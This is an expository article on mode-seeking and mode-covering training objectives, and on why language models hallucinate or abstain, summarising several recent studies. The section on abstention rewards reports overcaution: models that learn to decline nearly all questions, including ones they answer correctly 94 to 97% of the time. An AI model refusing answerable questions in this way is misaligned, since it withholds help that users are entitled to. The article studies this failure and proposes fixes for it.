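# How mode-seeking and mode-covering training objectives shape what generative models produce off distribution

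## Modes, divergences and two meanings of "off distribution"

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs, sentences or recorded movements, and produces new items of the same kind. Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution, q, which training adjusts to resemble p, the distribution the examples came from. Examples usually cluster: photographs of pets into cats and dogs, and answers to a common question into a handful of usual replies. A region where a distribution concentrates its probability is called a *mode*. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than negligible probability, and an output is *off-support* if p gives it negligible probability.

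The words "negligible" and "practically" matter because probability or density is rarely exactly zero. A Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, has positive density everywhere on the line. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a language model gives strictly positive probability to each of the 50,000 or so word fragments (*tokens*) in its vocabulary at every step of writing. Strictly speaking, nothing lies outside such a model's support. It is more useful to ask how much probability the model gives to outputs that the data would practically never contain.

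A model can misfit its data by putting probability where the data have none, or by leaving out part of what the data contain. Textbooks attribute the balance between these two errors to the training objective. *Mode-covering* objectives tend to produce models that give probability to every mode, at the risk of giving some to the space between modes. *Mode-seeking* objectives tend to produce models that fit some modes well and miss the others. Researchers dispute how well this account predicts the behaviour of large models. The same errors can also come from the network's capacity and smoothness, the choice of data or, in training by reward, the target that the reward defines.

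### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It comes in two directions:

forward KL: KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

reverse KL: KL(q || p) = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

The sums run over all possible outputs x and become integrals when x is continuous. Both quantities are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The names follow the convention that p stays fixed while training changes q, which *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) states explicitly. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls the same pair "inclusive" and "exclusive" KL.

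Forward KL averages over the data, so an output that never occurs in the data has zero weight, however often the model produces it. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, so a kind of data that the model never produces has zero weight.

Suppose a model matches the data distribution except that it puts 5% of its probability on outputs outside the data's support. On the data's support, q(x) is 0.95 p(x), so the log ratio is −log 0.95 and forward KL is 0.051 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits). Reverse KL is infinite because its sum includes outputs with positive q and zero p. If the model instead omits outputs that make up 5% of the data and scales up the rest, q(x) is p(x)/0.95 on the outputs it keeps. Forward KL is then infinite and reverse KL is 0.051 nats.

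Placing a share ε of a model's output off-support adds −log(1 − ε) to the forward KL. This grows slowly, reaching 0.69 nats when half the output is off-support and 4.61 nats when 99% of it is. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) warns that if a good image model is diluted until 99% of its samples are white noise, its log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, the gaps between competing models can run to thousands of nats, so the diluted model would barely drop in the ranking. Reverse KL is also 4.61 nats for a model that faithfully reproduces one hundredth of the data and nothing else.

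A model can therefore score well in either direction and still make many errors of one kind. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) makes the related objection that single-number divergences merge different failures into one figure. The alternative is to measure precision, the share of generated samples that the real distribution covers, separately from recall, the share of real samples that the model covers.

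The infinite penalties become finite once a model avoids exact zeros. If the model in the second case gives the missing 5% of the data a total probability of one in a million, forward KL drops from infinity to about 0.49 nats. Spreading a little probability over everything therefore avoids very large penalties while adding little to the loss, and Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) suggest in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that language models do this. When a word appears in the text, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave it, and this loss grows without limit as q approaches zero. Because the model cannot determine exactly which words are impossible in every context, it gives them all some probability. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution of next words and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution with a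 small weight. This mixture is an idealisation, but it shows why a model trained on forward KL would place some probability outside the data's support even when its main predictions are excellent.

### One bell curve and two clusters

The standard illustration, which appears in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016), fits a single Gaussian to data drawn from two. Suppose 70% of the data come from N(−3, 1), a Gaussian with mean −3 and variance 1, and 30% from N(3, 1). The model has only two adjustable parameters, its mean μ and variance σ².

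Forward KL has an exact solution here. Part of the formula depends only on p, and training cannot change it. What remains is the average of −log q over the data:

½ log(2πσ²) + E[(x − μ)²] / (2σ²)

Setting the derivatives with respect to μ and σ² to zero gives the mean and variance of the data. In the example, the mean is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2 and the variance is 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 6² = 8.56. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) proves more generally that forward KL has a unique minimiser within an exponential family, such as the Gaussians, and that this minimiser matches the data's averages of the family's defining statistics (x and x² for a Gaussian).

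This Gaussian describes neither cluster. It puts about 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the data have 2.3%. Its most likely output is −1.2, in the tail of the larger cluster. This mode-covering fit also puts too much probability beyond the clusters, with about 5% of its samples below −6, where the data have 0.1%.

Reverse KL has no such formula and has more than one local minimum. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) finds two for a pair of equally weighted Gaussians, one near each cluster. With unequal weights, one minimum is deeper than the other. The deeper one lies near N(−3, 1) and has a divergence of about −log 0.7, or 0.36 nats, by the same arithmetic as before, because the model reproduces 70% of the data faithfully and omits 30%.

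*CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing slow video generators into fast ones, proves this result for an idealised case. If the clusters do not overlap and the model can copy only one of them, but copies it perfectly, reverse KL equals minus the logarithm of that cluster's weight, so copying the heaviest cluster minimises it. If the copy is imperfect, the misfit inside the cluster adds to the reverse KL. Zhang and colleagues say that reverse KL never penalises the absence of the other modes, which is slightly too strong, because the 0.36 nats are a small, finite penalty for that absence. Forward KL would penalise it much more heavily.

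Scoring the candidates in both directions shows how sharply the verdicts differ.

| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −1.2, variance 8.56 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Mean −3, variance 1 | 4.79 | 0.35 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 11.99 | 1.20 |

The 0.35 is slightly below −log 0.7 because the clusters overlap a little. The last row is the worst choice by either measure, but a reverse-KL fit that starts near 3 will stay there because every small step away increases the reverse KL. The mode it settles on therefore depends on the starting point as well as the weights.

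Many arguments have relied on pictures like this one. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) reports the suggestion that likelihood-trained models produce low-fidelity images because they average over modes, and the corresponding advice to use reverse KL when quality matters more than coverage. Both inferences assume that an image model fits images roughly the way one bell curve fits two clusters.

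### What changes when the model is flexible

The difference between the two directions depends on that assumption. If the model family contains p itself, both divergences have the same best solution, q = p, where they reach zero. Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026) state the condition in these terms in *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy*. Theis and colleagues had made much the same point, that most training methods arrive at the same answer given a correct model and unlimited data.

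In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fit a two-humped target first with a two-parameter Gaussian and then with a categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each position along the axis. The Gaussian settles on one hump under reverse KL and stretches over both under forward KL, as textbooks describe. The categorical model reproduces both humps under either direction. They conclude that the textbook intuition need not hold for flexible distributions, among which they count foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots.

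Goodfellow points out that reverse KL favours as many of the data's modes as the model can represent, so it does not inherently reduce variety. In the example above, a model with two bell curves could remove the entire 0.36-nat penalty by using the second one for the smaller cluster.

Training may still not reach the shared optimum, and the gradients give a reason to doubt that it will. For a categorical model whose probabilities come from adjustable scores, one per output, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* gives the slope of each divergence with respect to a score. For forward KL, the slope is q − p. For reverse KL, it is q multiplied by the amount by which the output's log ratio, log(q/p), exceeds its average under the model.

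Suppose that an answer has probability 0.3 in the target and one in a million in the model, which otherwise matches the target's proportions. Forward KL pushes the answer's score up with strength 0.3. Reverse KL pushes it up with strength of about 0.000013, some 23,000 times weaker, because its gradient is multiplied by the model's own probability for the answer. A flexible model that has lost a mode can therefore go without it for a very long time under reverse KL, even though the best solution includes it. Sampling makes recovery harder still, because a model that estimates the gradient from its own outputs will hardly ever draw the missing answer.

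It is also uncertain how freely large networks can fit a distribution. A categorical distribution over a few dozen positions can set each probability independently. But by Aboulalaâ's count there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, and no network has a separate setting for each. A network shares parameters between similar contexts, so raising the probability of one sentence also raises the probability of similar ones. Aboulalaâ treats the true distribution of language as one that a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, cannot represent. On this view, a large model is far more flexible than a bell curve but still cannot fit every distribution. Its errors should then depend on which outputs the network treats as similar, a factor that does not appear in either KL formula.

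Coverage also depends on the data, because a mode-covering objective covers only the modes in its training set. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that starts with several Gaussian modes and then trains by forward KL on examples from some of them. At the optimum, every unrepresented mode has a weight of exactly zero. Forward KL is called mode-covering, yet here it correctly removes whole behaviours, because the target distribution no longer includes them. In a real network, smoothing and early stopping would leave some weight on these modes. Anyone who calls an objective mode-covering should still specify whether it covers the modes of the original corpus or those of the last dataset the model saw.

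### Four ways of training

The choice between forward and reverse KL often depends on what information about the target is available. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), forward KL is workable when one can draw samples from the target, and reverse KL when one can compute the target's density at a given point. For example, a set of photographs provides samples but no density, while a reward function can score any output but provides no samples of good ones.

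*Likelihood* training adjusts the model to give the training examples as high a probability as possible, which amounts to minimising forward KL from the training set to the model. Language models first learn this way, by predicting text one token at a time.

*Adversarial* training sets a generator, which turns random noise into samples, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real examples. It rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator. In theory, this resembles minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two, but Theis and colleagues caution that the objective used in practice can be very different.

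*Diffusion* training adds noise to real examples in many small steps and teaches a network to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new example. That example can fall between two modes, as when an image model draws a hand with extra fingers.

*Reward-based* training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It usually also penalises the model for drifting away from a *reference model*, the model from which training started. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with the standard penalty, this is the same as minimising reverse KL to a *target distribution* defined by the reward and the reference model.

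### Unfamiliar inputs, off-support outputs and unsafe outputs

Most models in use produce an output y in response to an input x, such as a prompt, a caption or a camera image. "Off distribution" can refer to either. An *unfamiliar input* is unlike the inputs in training. An *off-support output* is one that the data would practically never contain, whatever the input. Either can easily occur without the other. A model asked for a bread recipe in a dialect that is rare in its training data may still produce an ordinary recipe. Asking for a picture of a teapot is a familiar request, but the model may produce a teapot with two spouts.

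The KL account explains much less about off-distribution inputs than about off-distribution outputs. Training a model with inputs minimises the divergence between the right distribution of outputs and the model's own, averaged over the inputs in the training data. Aboulalaâ writes this out for language models, where the input is the text so far and each context counts in proportion to its frequency in the corpus. A context that never appears in the corpus has no weight, and reversing the divergence inside the average would not change that, since the weights on the inputs stay the same. Neither direction of KL therefore determines what the model does with an input that is truly unlike the training data. That depends on how the network extends what it learned elsewhere, and so on its architecture, its smoothness and the accidents of optimisation.

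In models that write step by step, however, one kind of departure leads to the other, because each output becomes part of the next input. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple language model that counts which words follow each four-word sequence in its corpus. They mix in a small uniform probability over the whole vocabulary. The text reads smoothly until the model draws a word that its counts alone would have ruled out. From then on, the preceding four words form a sequence that does not occur in the corpus, so the model draws from the uniform distribution alone and produces a string of unrelated words.

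Neural models share far more between contexts and recover better, but a small chance of an implausible token at each step still compounds over a long output. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of writing 500 tokens without drawing from the tail is then 0.97 to the power 500, about one in four million. Yet that 3% adds only 0.03 nats per token to the forward KL.

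The common remedy is to cut off the tail of the distribution during generation. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of words whose combined probability reaches p. This reduces off-support words but also drops legitimate ones. After a document's opening word "Donald", the language model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other surname. Hewitt and colleagues propose scoring such methods on both errors, with one weight for the true probability lost and another for the probability left off the support. Someone who wants few nonsensical continuations will set the second weight high. The same trained model can thus lean towards covering or seeking, depending on a sampling setting that is separate from its training.

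Safety is separate from both. Whether an output is unsafe depends on the effects it would have in the world, which neither formula measures. A corpus gathered from the web contains plenty of insults, working malicious code and bad medical advice. A model that reproduces them is well inside its data's support and is doing what likelihood training rewards. Aboulalaâ's remark that high probability means typical, not correct, applies to harm as well as truth. Off-support outputs also differ in safety, since the two-spouted teapot is harmless, while an invented drug dose that no source has ever given may be both off-support and dangerous.

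In the two-cluster example, knowing the direction of the divergence is of little use for predicting harm without also knowing where the harm lies in the target and how much of the target the model can represent. If the smaller cluster, with 30% of the data, stands for harmful answers, the reverse-KL fit near N(−3, 1) drops it almost entirely, and mode-seeking looks like a safety measure. If the larger cluster is the harmful one, the same fit produces harmful answers nearly all the time, although only 70% of the data were harmful. The forward-KL fit keeps some of each cluster in both cases, but a quarter of its output comes from the near-empty middle, which may be harmless nonsense or may be worse than either cluster.

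## A language model asked about things it does not know

When asked for the birthday of a village mayor who appears nowhere in its training data, a chatbot will often reply with a date, since the question has an ordinary form, but the date is almost certainly wrong. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a *hallucination*. Likelihood training gives no weight to contexts missing from the corpus, so the direction of the KL divergence does not determine which date the model gives. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) traced such answers to finetuning examples that were unfamiliar to the model.

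Chatbots learn in two stages. *Pretraining* fits the model to a broad corpus, and *finetuning* continues training on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions with good answers. Some of those questions concern facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Kang and colleagues call these examples unfamiliar, and hypothesise that when the finetuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it defaults to the kind of answer that these examples contained.

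### The blind guess

When a finetuning question is familiar, the pretrained network already links it to the answer, and training only has to bring the link out. An unfamiliar question offers no such link, so the network would have to memorise the answer from scratch. It can lower its loss more cheaply by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. Kang and colleagues define the best guess of this sort as

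P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ L(P(y), s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar finetuning examples, s_i is the training signal for example i (a target answer or a reward function), and L is the loss. Because P does not depend on the question, the guess, called the model's *default response*, is the same for every unfamiliar question.

In supervised finetuning, the loss is −log P(s_i), where s_i is the target answer. A model that minimises this loss on unfamiliar examples gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples. If 70% of them have the answer "yes", the model by default says "yes" to unfamiliar questions 70% of the time.

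Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, using MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, A to D. They showed the pretrained model a few sample questions with answers, then recorded the probability it gave to the right answer for a new question. They counted a question as unfamiliar if that probability was below about 70%. They then finetuned two models, each on a different dataset. In both datasets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly over A to D in one dataset, but were split equally between B and C in the other.

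On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. A habit from pretraining would not easily explain the preference for B and C, since the two models differed only in the labels on unfamiliar examples.

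A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short free-form answers. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. The researchers trained one model on the true answers to every question. It answered familiar questions mostly correctly and gave more false answers as familiarity fell. For another model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave this answer more often as familiarity fell.

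A third model, the control, was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions. It said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it could answer the question. To teach a model to say "I don't know" selectively, the labels therefore have to be on questions that this particular model cannot answer. This also means that the network has some internal signal of unfamiliarity that training can use.

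Kang and colleagues acknowledge limits to this account. It describes wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. Their test questions also came from the same source as the finetuning questions, so they tested the model on new facts but not on unfamiliar formats.

### Rewards also set the default

The same formula applies to reinforcement learning, where the best blind guess is the response that earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues added a fifth option, E, to MMLU questions for declining to answer. The reward was +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, and either −3 or 0 for declining, depending on the version.

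A random guess among four letters is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. That is higher than the reward for declining in the first version (−3) but lower than in the second (0). More generally, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected reward of 5q − 3, which is never worse than declining in the first version and is better in the second only when q exceeds 0.6. As questions became less familiar, the model in the first version increasingly guessed and the model in the second increasingly declined. TriviaQA gave the same pattern.

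In the MMLU experiment, Kang and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero. This removed the reverse KL term, so the switch from guessing to declining came from a single number in the reward. However, both models started from a supervised model that already chose E half the time, which gave the training plenty of refusals to reinforce.

The type of objective still affects how the model's default answers are distributed. Suppose B is the right answer to 40% of the unfamiliar questions and each other letter to 20%. Likelihood training teaches the model to answer in these proportions, which makes it right 28% of the time. Under the rewards above, it would then average −1.6 per question, compared with −1.0 if it always answered B. Without a penalty tying the model to the reference model, reward training therefore favours always answering B.

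Defaults can also enter through the *reward model*, a network trained to score answers when checking each one would be too slow. Kang and colleagues trained such networks to judge whether an answer was true. The networks generally rated unfamiliar answers true if all the unfamiliar examples in training were true, and false if those examples were all false. Rating unfamiliar answers true by default is dangerous because it rewards the language model for inventing things.

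To avoid this, the researchers trained a reward model on answers written by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to score such answers low. They compared it with a reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, a stronger model from OpenAI. In biographies, the share of true facts was 0.47 after supervised finetuning, 0.53 after training with the GPT-3.5-based reward model and 0.64 after training with the Llama-based one. For plots of books and films, the shares were 0.45, 0.54 and 0.80. The supervised model described the obscure *Sam and Friends* as the story of a small yellow dog, while the model trained with the Llama-based reward model described it only as a series of short films with puppets.

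### Tests on newer models

Later experiments on larger question sets fit the main prediction. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and averaged the results over four question-answering benchmarks. The figures below are percentages for the model without a search tool. The last column shows the percentage of questions answered neither correctly nor incorrectly.

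| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised, true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, "I don't know" on unknown questions | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reward: right +1, wrong −1, declining −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reward: right +1, wrong −1, declining 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Supervised training and reward training each produced one model that never declines and another that declines nearly half the time, depending on the labels or rewards used. The training method affected how well the model chose when to decline. Supervised "I don't know" labels lowered accuracy by 12 points, while the three-level reward lowered it by about one. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 22.7% to 9.8% under the labels and to 18.6% under the reward. These figures concern the choice between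 answering and declining, and do not show whether the wrong answers follow the blind guess.

*TIAR* (2026) points out that under the three-level reward, answering has an expected reward of 2q − 1, where q is the chance of being right. The best policy is therefore to decline whenever q is below 50%, however hard the questions are. A developer might raise the penalty for errors to make a model more careful, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that this can make a model refuse questions it can answer.

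Che and colleagues rewarded a right answer with +1, a wrong one with −λ and declining with 0, which makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything loses points on average. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. Training on the hard questions had made the model decline the easy ones too, because the same parameters govern both. The researchers prove that a model with a separate adjustable score for each question would not collapse in this way.

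As in the earlier example of a lost mode, the usual penalty, KL(model || reference), pulls only weakly on outputs the model hardly ever produces, which here are answers. Che and colleagues show that the slope of the reward shrinks by the same factor, so once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty moves it much. The penalty for never answering is also small. If the reference answers 88% of questions, the penalty is −log 0.12, or 2.12 nats, which is 0.02 reward points at a typical coefficient of 0.01. The opposite divergence, KL(reference || model), would keep the answer rate above a floor.

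A single run on the 7B model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The experiments restricted the first word to a choice between answering and refusing, so refusals in free text may behave differently. Che and colleagues propose training the model to always answer and to report its confidence separately, then withholding low-confidence answers at deployment. Trained this way, the 7B model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. They see no conflict with *TruthRL*, because its penalty was only 1 and answering may not have lost reward on average across its training mixture.

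The training algorithm can also change the effective reward. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and scales their rewards by the spread within the group. If the group contains only one attempted answer, the scaling removes the effect of the penalty's size, and Che and colleagues show that the cut-off moves to 50% for any λ. At λ = 4.5, where the intended cut-off is 82%, GRPO then trains the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right. *KARL* (2026) notes that the model stops learning from a question once every answer in the group earns the same reward.

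Some false answers have other causes. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly before finetuning and wrongly afterwards. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown ones. Models trained only on known facts showed no such fall.

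Kaplan and colleagues taught the model up to a million invented places to test whether this damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, in which case any unknown fact should cause it. Places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", reduced accuracy on real places by as much as 39 points, while places with random codes for names reduced it by at most 4. With 10,000 invented places, the damage grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real names. New facts overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar way. This explanation supplements the default-response account, which concerns questions the model could never answer. Adding a penalty, KL(earlier || current), for drifting from an earlier copy of the model cut the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

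A model can also answer wrongly when it has learned every relevant fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many of these errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the deciding facts. In the paper's everyday example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there, presumably because short distances are usually associated with walking.

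Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequent associations that outweigh the details of the prompt. Their theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the model's relative preference between the two candidates. This is close to assuming the result, but the experiments do not depend on that assumption. In these cases the fallback varies with the words of the question, so it is not a single default for all inputs.

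### Why validity and variety conflict

A model could avoid false answers by always declining or by repeating a few safe sentences. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) contains a theorem about whether a generator can avoid falsehood without giving up variety.

Their setting treats a "language" as a set of strings, and K is the set of valid ones. The learner knows only that K is somewhere on a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. It receives n random examples from K, the set S_n, and produces a generator G_n. The support of G_n, supp(G_n), is the set of strings it can output. Two properties then describe success as n grows:

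consistency: the probability that supp(G_n) ⊆ K \ S_n tends to 1

breadth: the probability that supp(G_n) ⊇ K \ S_n tends to 1

A consistent generator eventually produces only valid new strings, and a generator with breadth can eventually produce all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues connect breadth with a finite forward KL and consistency with a finite reverse KL.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that consistency alone is possible for every countable list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues later proved that consistency and breadth together are impossible for any list that is not *identifiable in the limit*, meaning that no procedure can always settle on the true candidate after finitely many mistakes. According to results that go back to Gold in 1967, most interesting lists are not identifiable in the limit. Kalavasis and colleagues' proof covers any generator that writes one token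 at a time, and later work removed this restriction.

For example, suppose one candidate language contains every string and, for each string s, another contains every string except s. Suppose also that some generator achieves both consistency and breadth on these languages. We show it examples from the full language until it can produce every string it has not yet seen. Then we pick one unseen string, s, and show it everything else. The examples now match those from the language without s, so consistency eventually forces the generator to drop s. We then show it s and repeat the process with another string. In the long run the generator sees the full language, but it keeps losing a valid string from its range and so never settles into breadth.

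The general proof turns such a generator into a method for identifying K. Examples of valid strings can never rule out a candidate language that is too large, since they also fit the larger language. But a generator with both properties has a range that eventually matches K, apart from the examples already seen. One could check each candidate against this range on more and more strings and choose the first that agrees. Every wrong candidate earlier on the list would eventually fail, leaving K. Since no method can identify K from examples of this kind, no such generator exists. Random examples require a further argument, because a list might in principle become identifiable when the order of examples is random. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that it does not.

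Negative examples remove the obstacle because they can show that a candidate is too large. In the small example, a single label marking s as invalid is enough. With a complete supply of valid and invalid strings, the learner can choose the first candidate that agrees with all the labels, and this works for every countable list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback after pretraining. But real feedback labels a limited number of outputs, and the result depends on the labels eventually including the strings that distinguish K from the other candidates.

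A language model that gives every token some probability already has breadth and is never consistent, so the theorem constrains it only after someone cuts off the tail of its distribution. The definitions also ignore how often a model is wrong, so a model violates consistency whether it gives one false string a probability of one in a trillion or answers every second question falsely. There is also no known test for whether a given list of candidate languages is identifiable.

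Researchers have since replaced the all-or-nothing properties with measures of degree. Kleinberg and Wei designed an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial fraction of the target language, and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) also studies breadth as a density. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement that generators achieve breadth in a timely way. It finds that consistent generators cannot meet this requirement, but that allowing rare hallucinations makes breadth learnable again. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives examples of languages for which allowing more hallucination does not increase breadth. The theorem therefore does not imply a fixed trade-off between the two faults, and a developer who tolerates more falsehoods may gain no breadth.

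Results that assume infinite data also don't describe what happens with a finite training set. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) defines hallucination and breadth for finite samples and notes that avoiding hallucination and achieving breadth are each trivial alone. A sampler that produces every possible string has full breadth without any training, and one that only repeats its training examples does not hallucinate.

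### From classification errors to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a lower limit on the error rate that applies before the limit of infinite data. They compare generating valid statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. A classifier must tell them apart in a test where half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. A pretrained model can serve as this classifier if one counts a response as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove

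err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is the gap between the model and the data in the total probability of responses above the threshold.

The proof counts two kinds of classification mistake. The classifier may accept errors, each of which has a model probability above 1/|E|, so their total model probability is at least their share of all errors. It may also reject valid responses. The model's total probability on responses at or below the threshold is at least the data's probability on these rejected responses, minus δ. Valid responses account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. Adding the error probabilities from the two parts gives the bound, where the factor of 2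 cancels the weight of one half that the classification test puts on each class.

A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If nothing in the training data distinguishes the right date from the others, the classifier is close to guessing, so its error rate, err_iiv, is near one half, and the model's error rate on such birthdays is near one. Kalai and colleagues use this to estimate the model's error rate from the *singleton rate*, the fraction of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

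The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, minus δ and a small term that depends on the number of wrong answers. At N = 10,000, the correction (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is 0.90, so the bound is negative for a 20% singleton rate and therefore uninformative. The correction falls to 0.12 at a million examples and 0.015 at 100 million. For birthdays with the same singleton rate, a well-calibrated model would have a guaranteed error rate of at least about 8% at a million examples and 18% at 100 million. The bound is therefore informative at the scale of pretraining, but many finetuning sets are too small for it to be useful.

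Maximum-likelihood training, which minimizes forward KL, drives δ towards zero in any model flexible enough to rescale the probabilities of the responses above the threshold. If their total probability were too high or too low, rescaling them would lower the loss. Besides missing facts, errors can come from limits in the model itself, which more data would not fix. For example, a model that sees only the previous two words cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". Kalai and colleagues show that it must err at least half the time on a balanced pair of such sentences.

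Hallucination is still avoidable. A program could answer questions from a database and a calculator, decline all others, and never err. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, likewise says that language models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain. The bound implies only that an error-free model must have a large δ on questions of this kind, and so must depart from the statistics of its training text, which finetuning can make it do.

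Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reply that calibration is not the root of the problem. They use Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, in which a model trained on a corpus produces statements without a prompt. If the model puts any probability on statements outside the corpus, which they call innovation, it hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating.

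That conclusion assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that true ones are rare. This is reasonable for birthdays but fails for "371 + 245 = 616", which a model can work out even if it appears in no corpus. The bound of Kalai and colleagues handles this difference better, because a learnable pattern lowers err_iiv and with it the minimum error rate. Neither result rules out a model that produces many new, true statements in a subject with rules.

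Kalai and colleagues also explain why false answers survive finetuning. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that says it doesn't know. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. This scoring has the same form as the rewards that Che and colleagues tested. It gives the right incentive to a test-taker that can follow the best policy, but using it directly as a training reward risks the collapse into refusal. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also attributes false answers to both next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluation.

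### Guessing the answer in advance

The experiments suggest that someone with access to the finetuning data can forecast a model's answers to unfamiliar questions before asking them. The forecast depends on the finetuning examples that the pretrained model cannot answer. As questions become less familiar, the answers of a model trained with supervision should approach the distribution of target answers in those examples. The answers of a model trained with rewards should approach the response that would earn the most reward on those examples if the model had to give it without reading the question.

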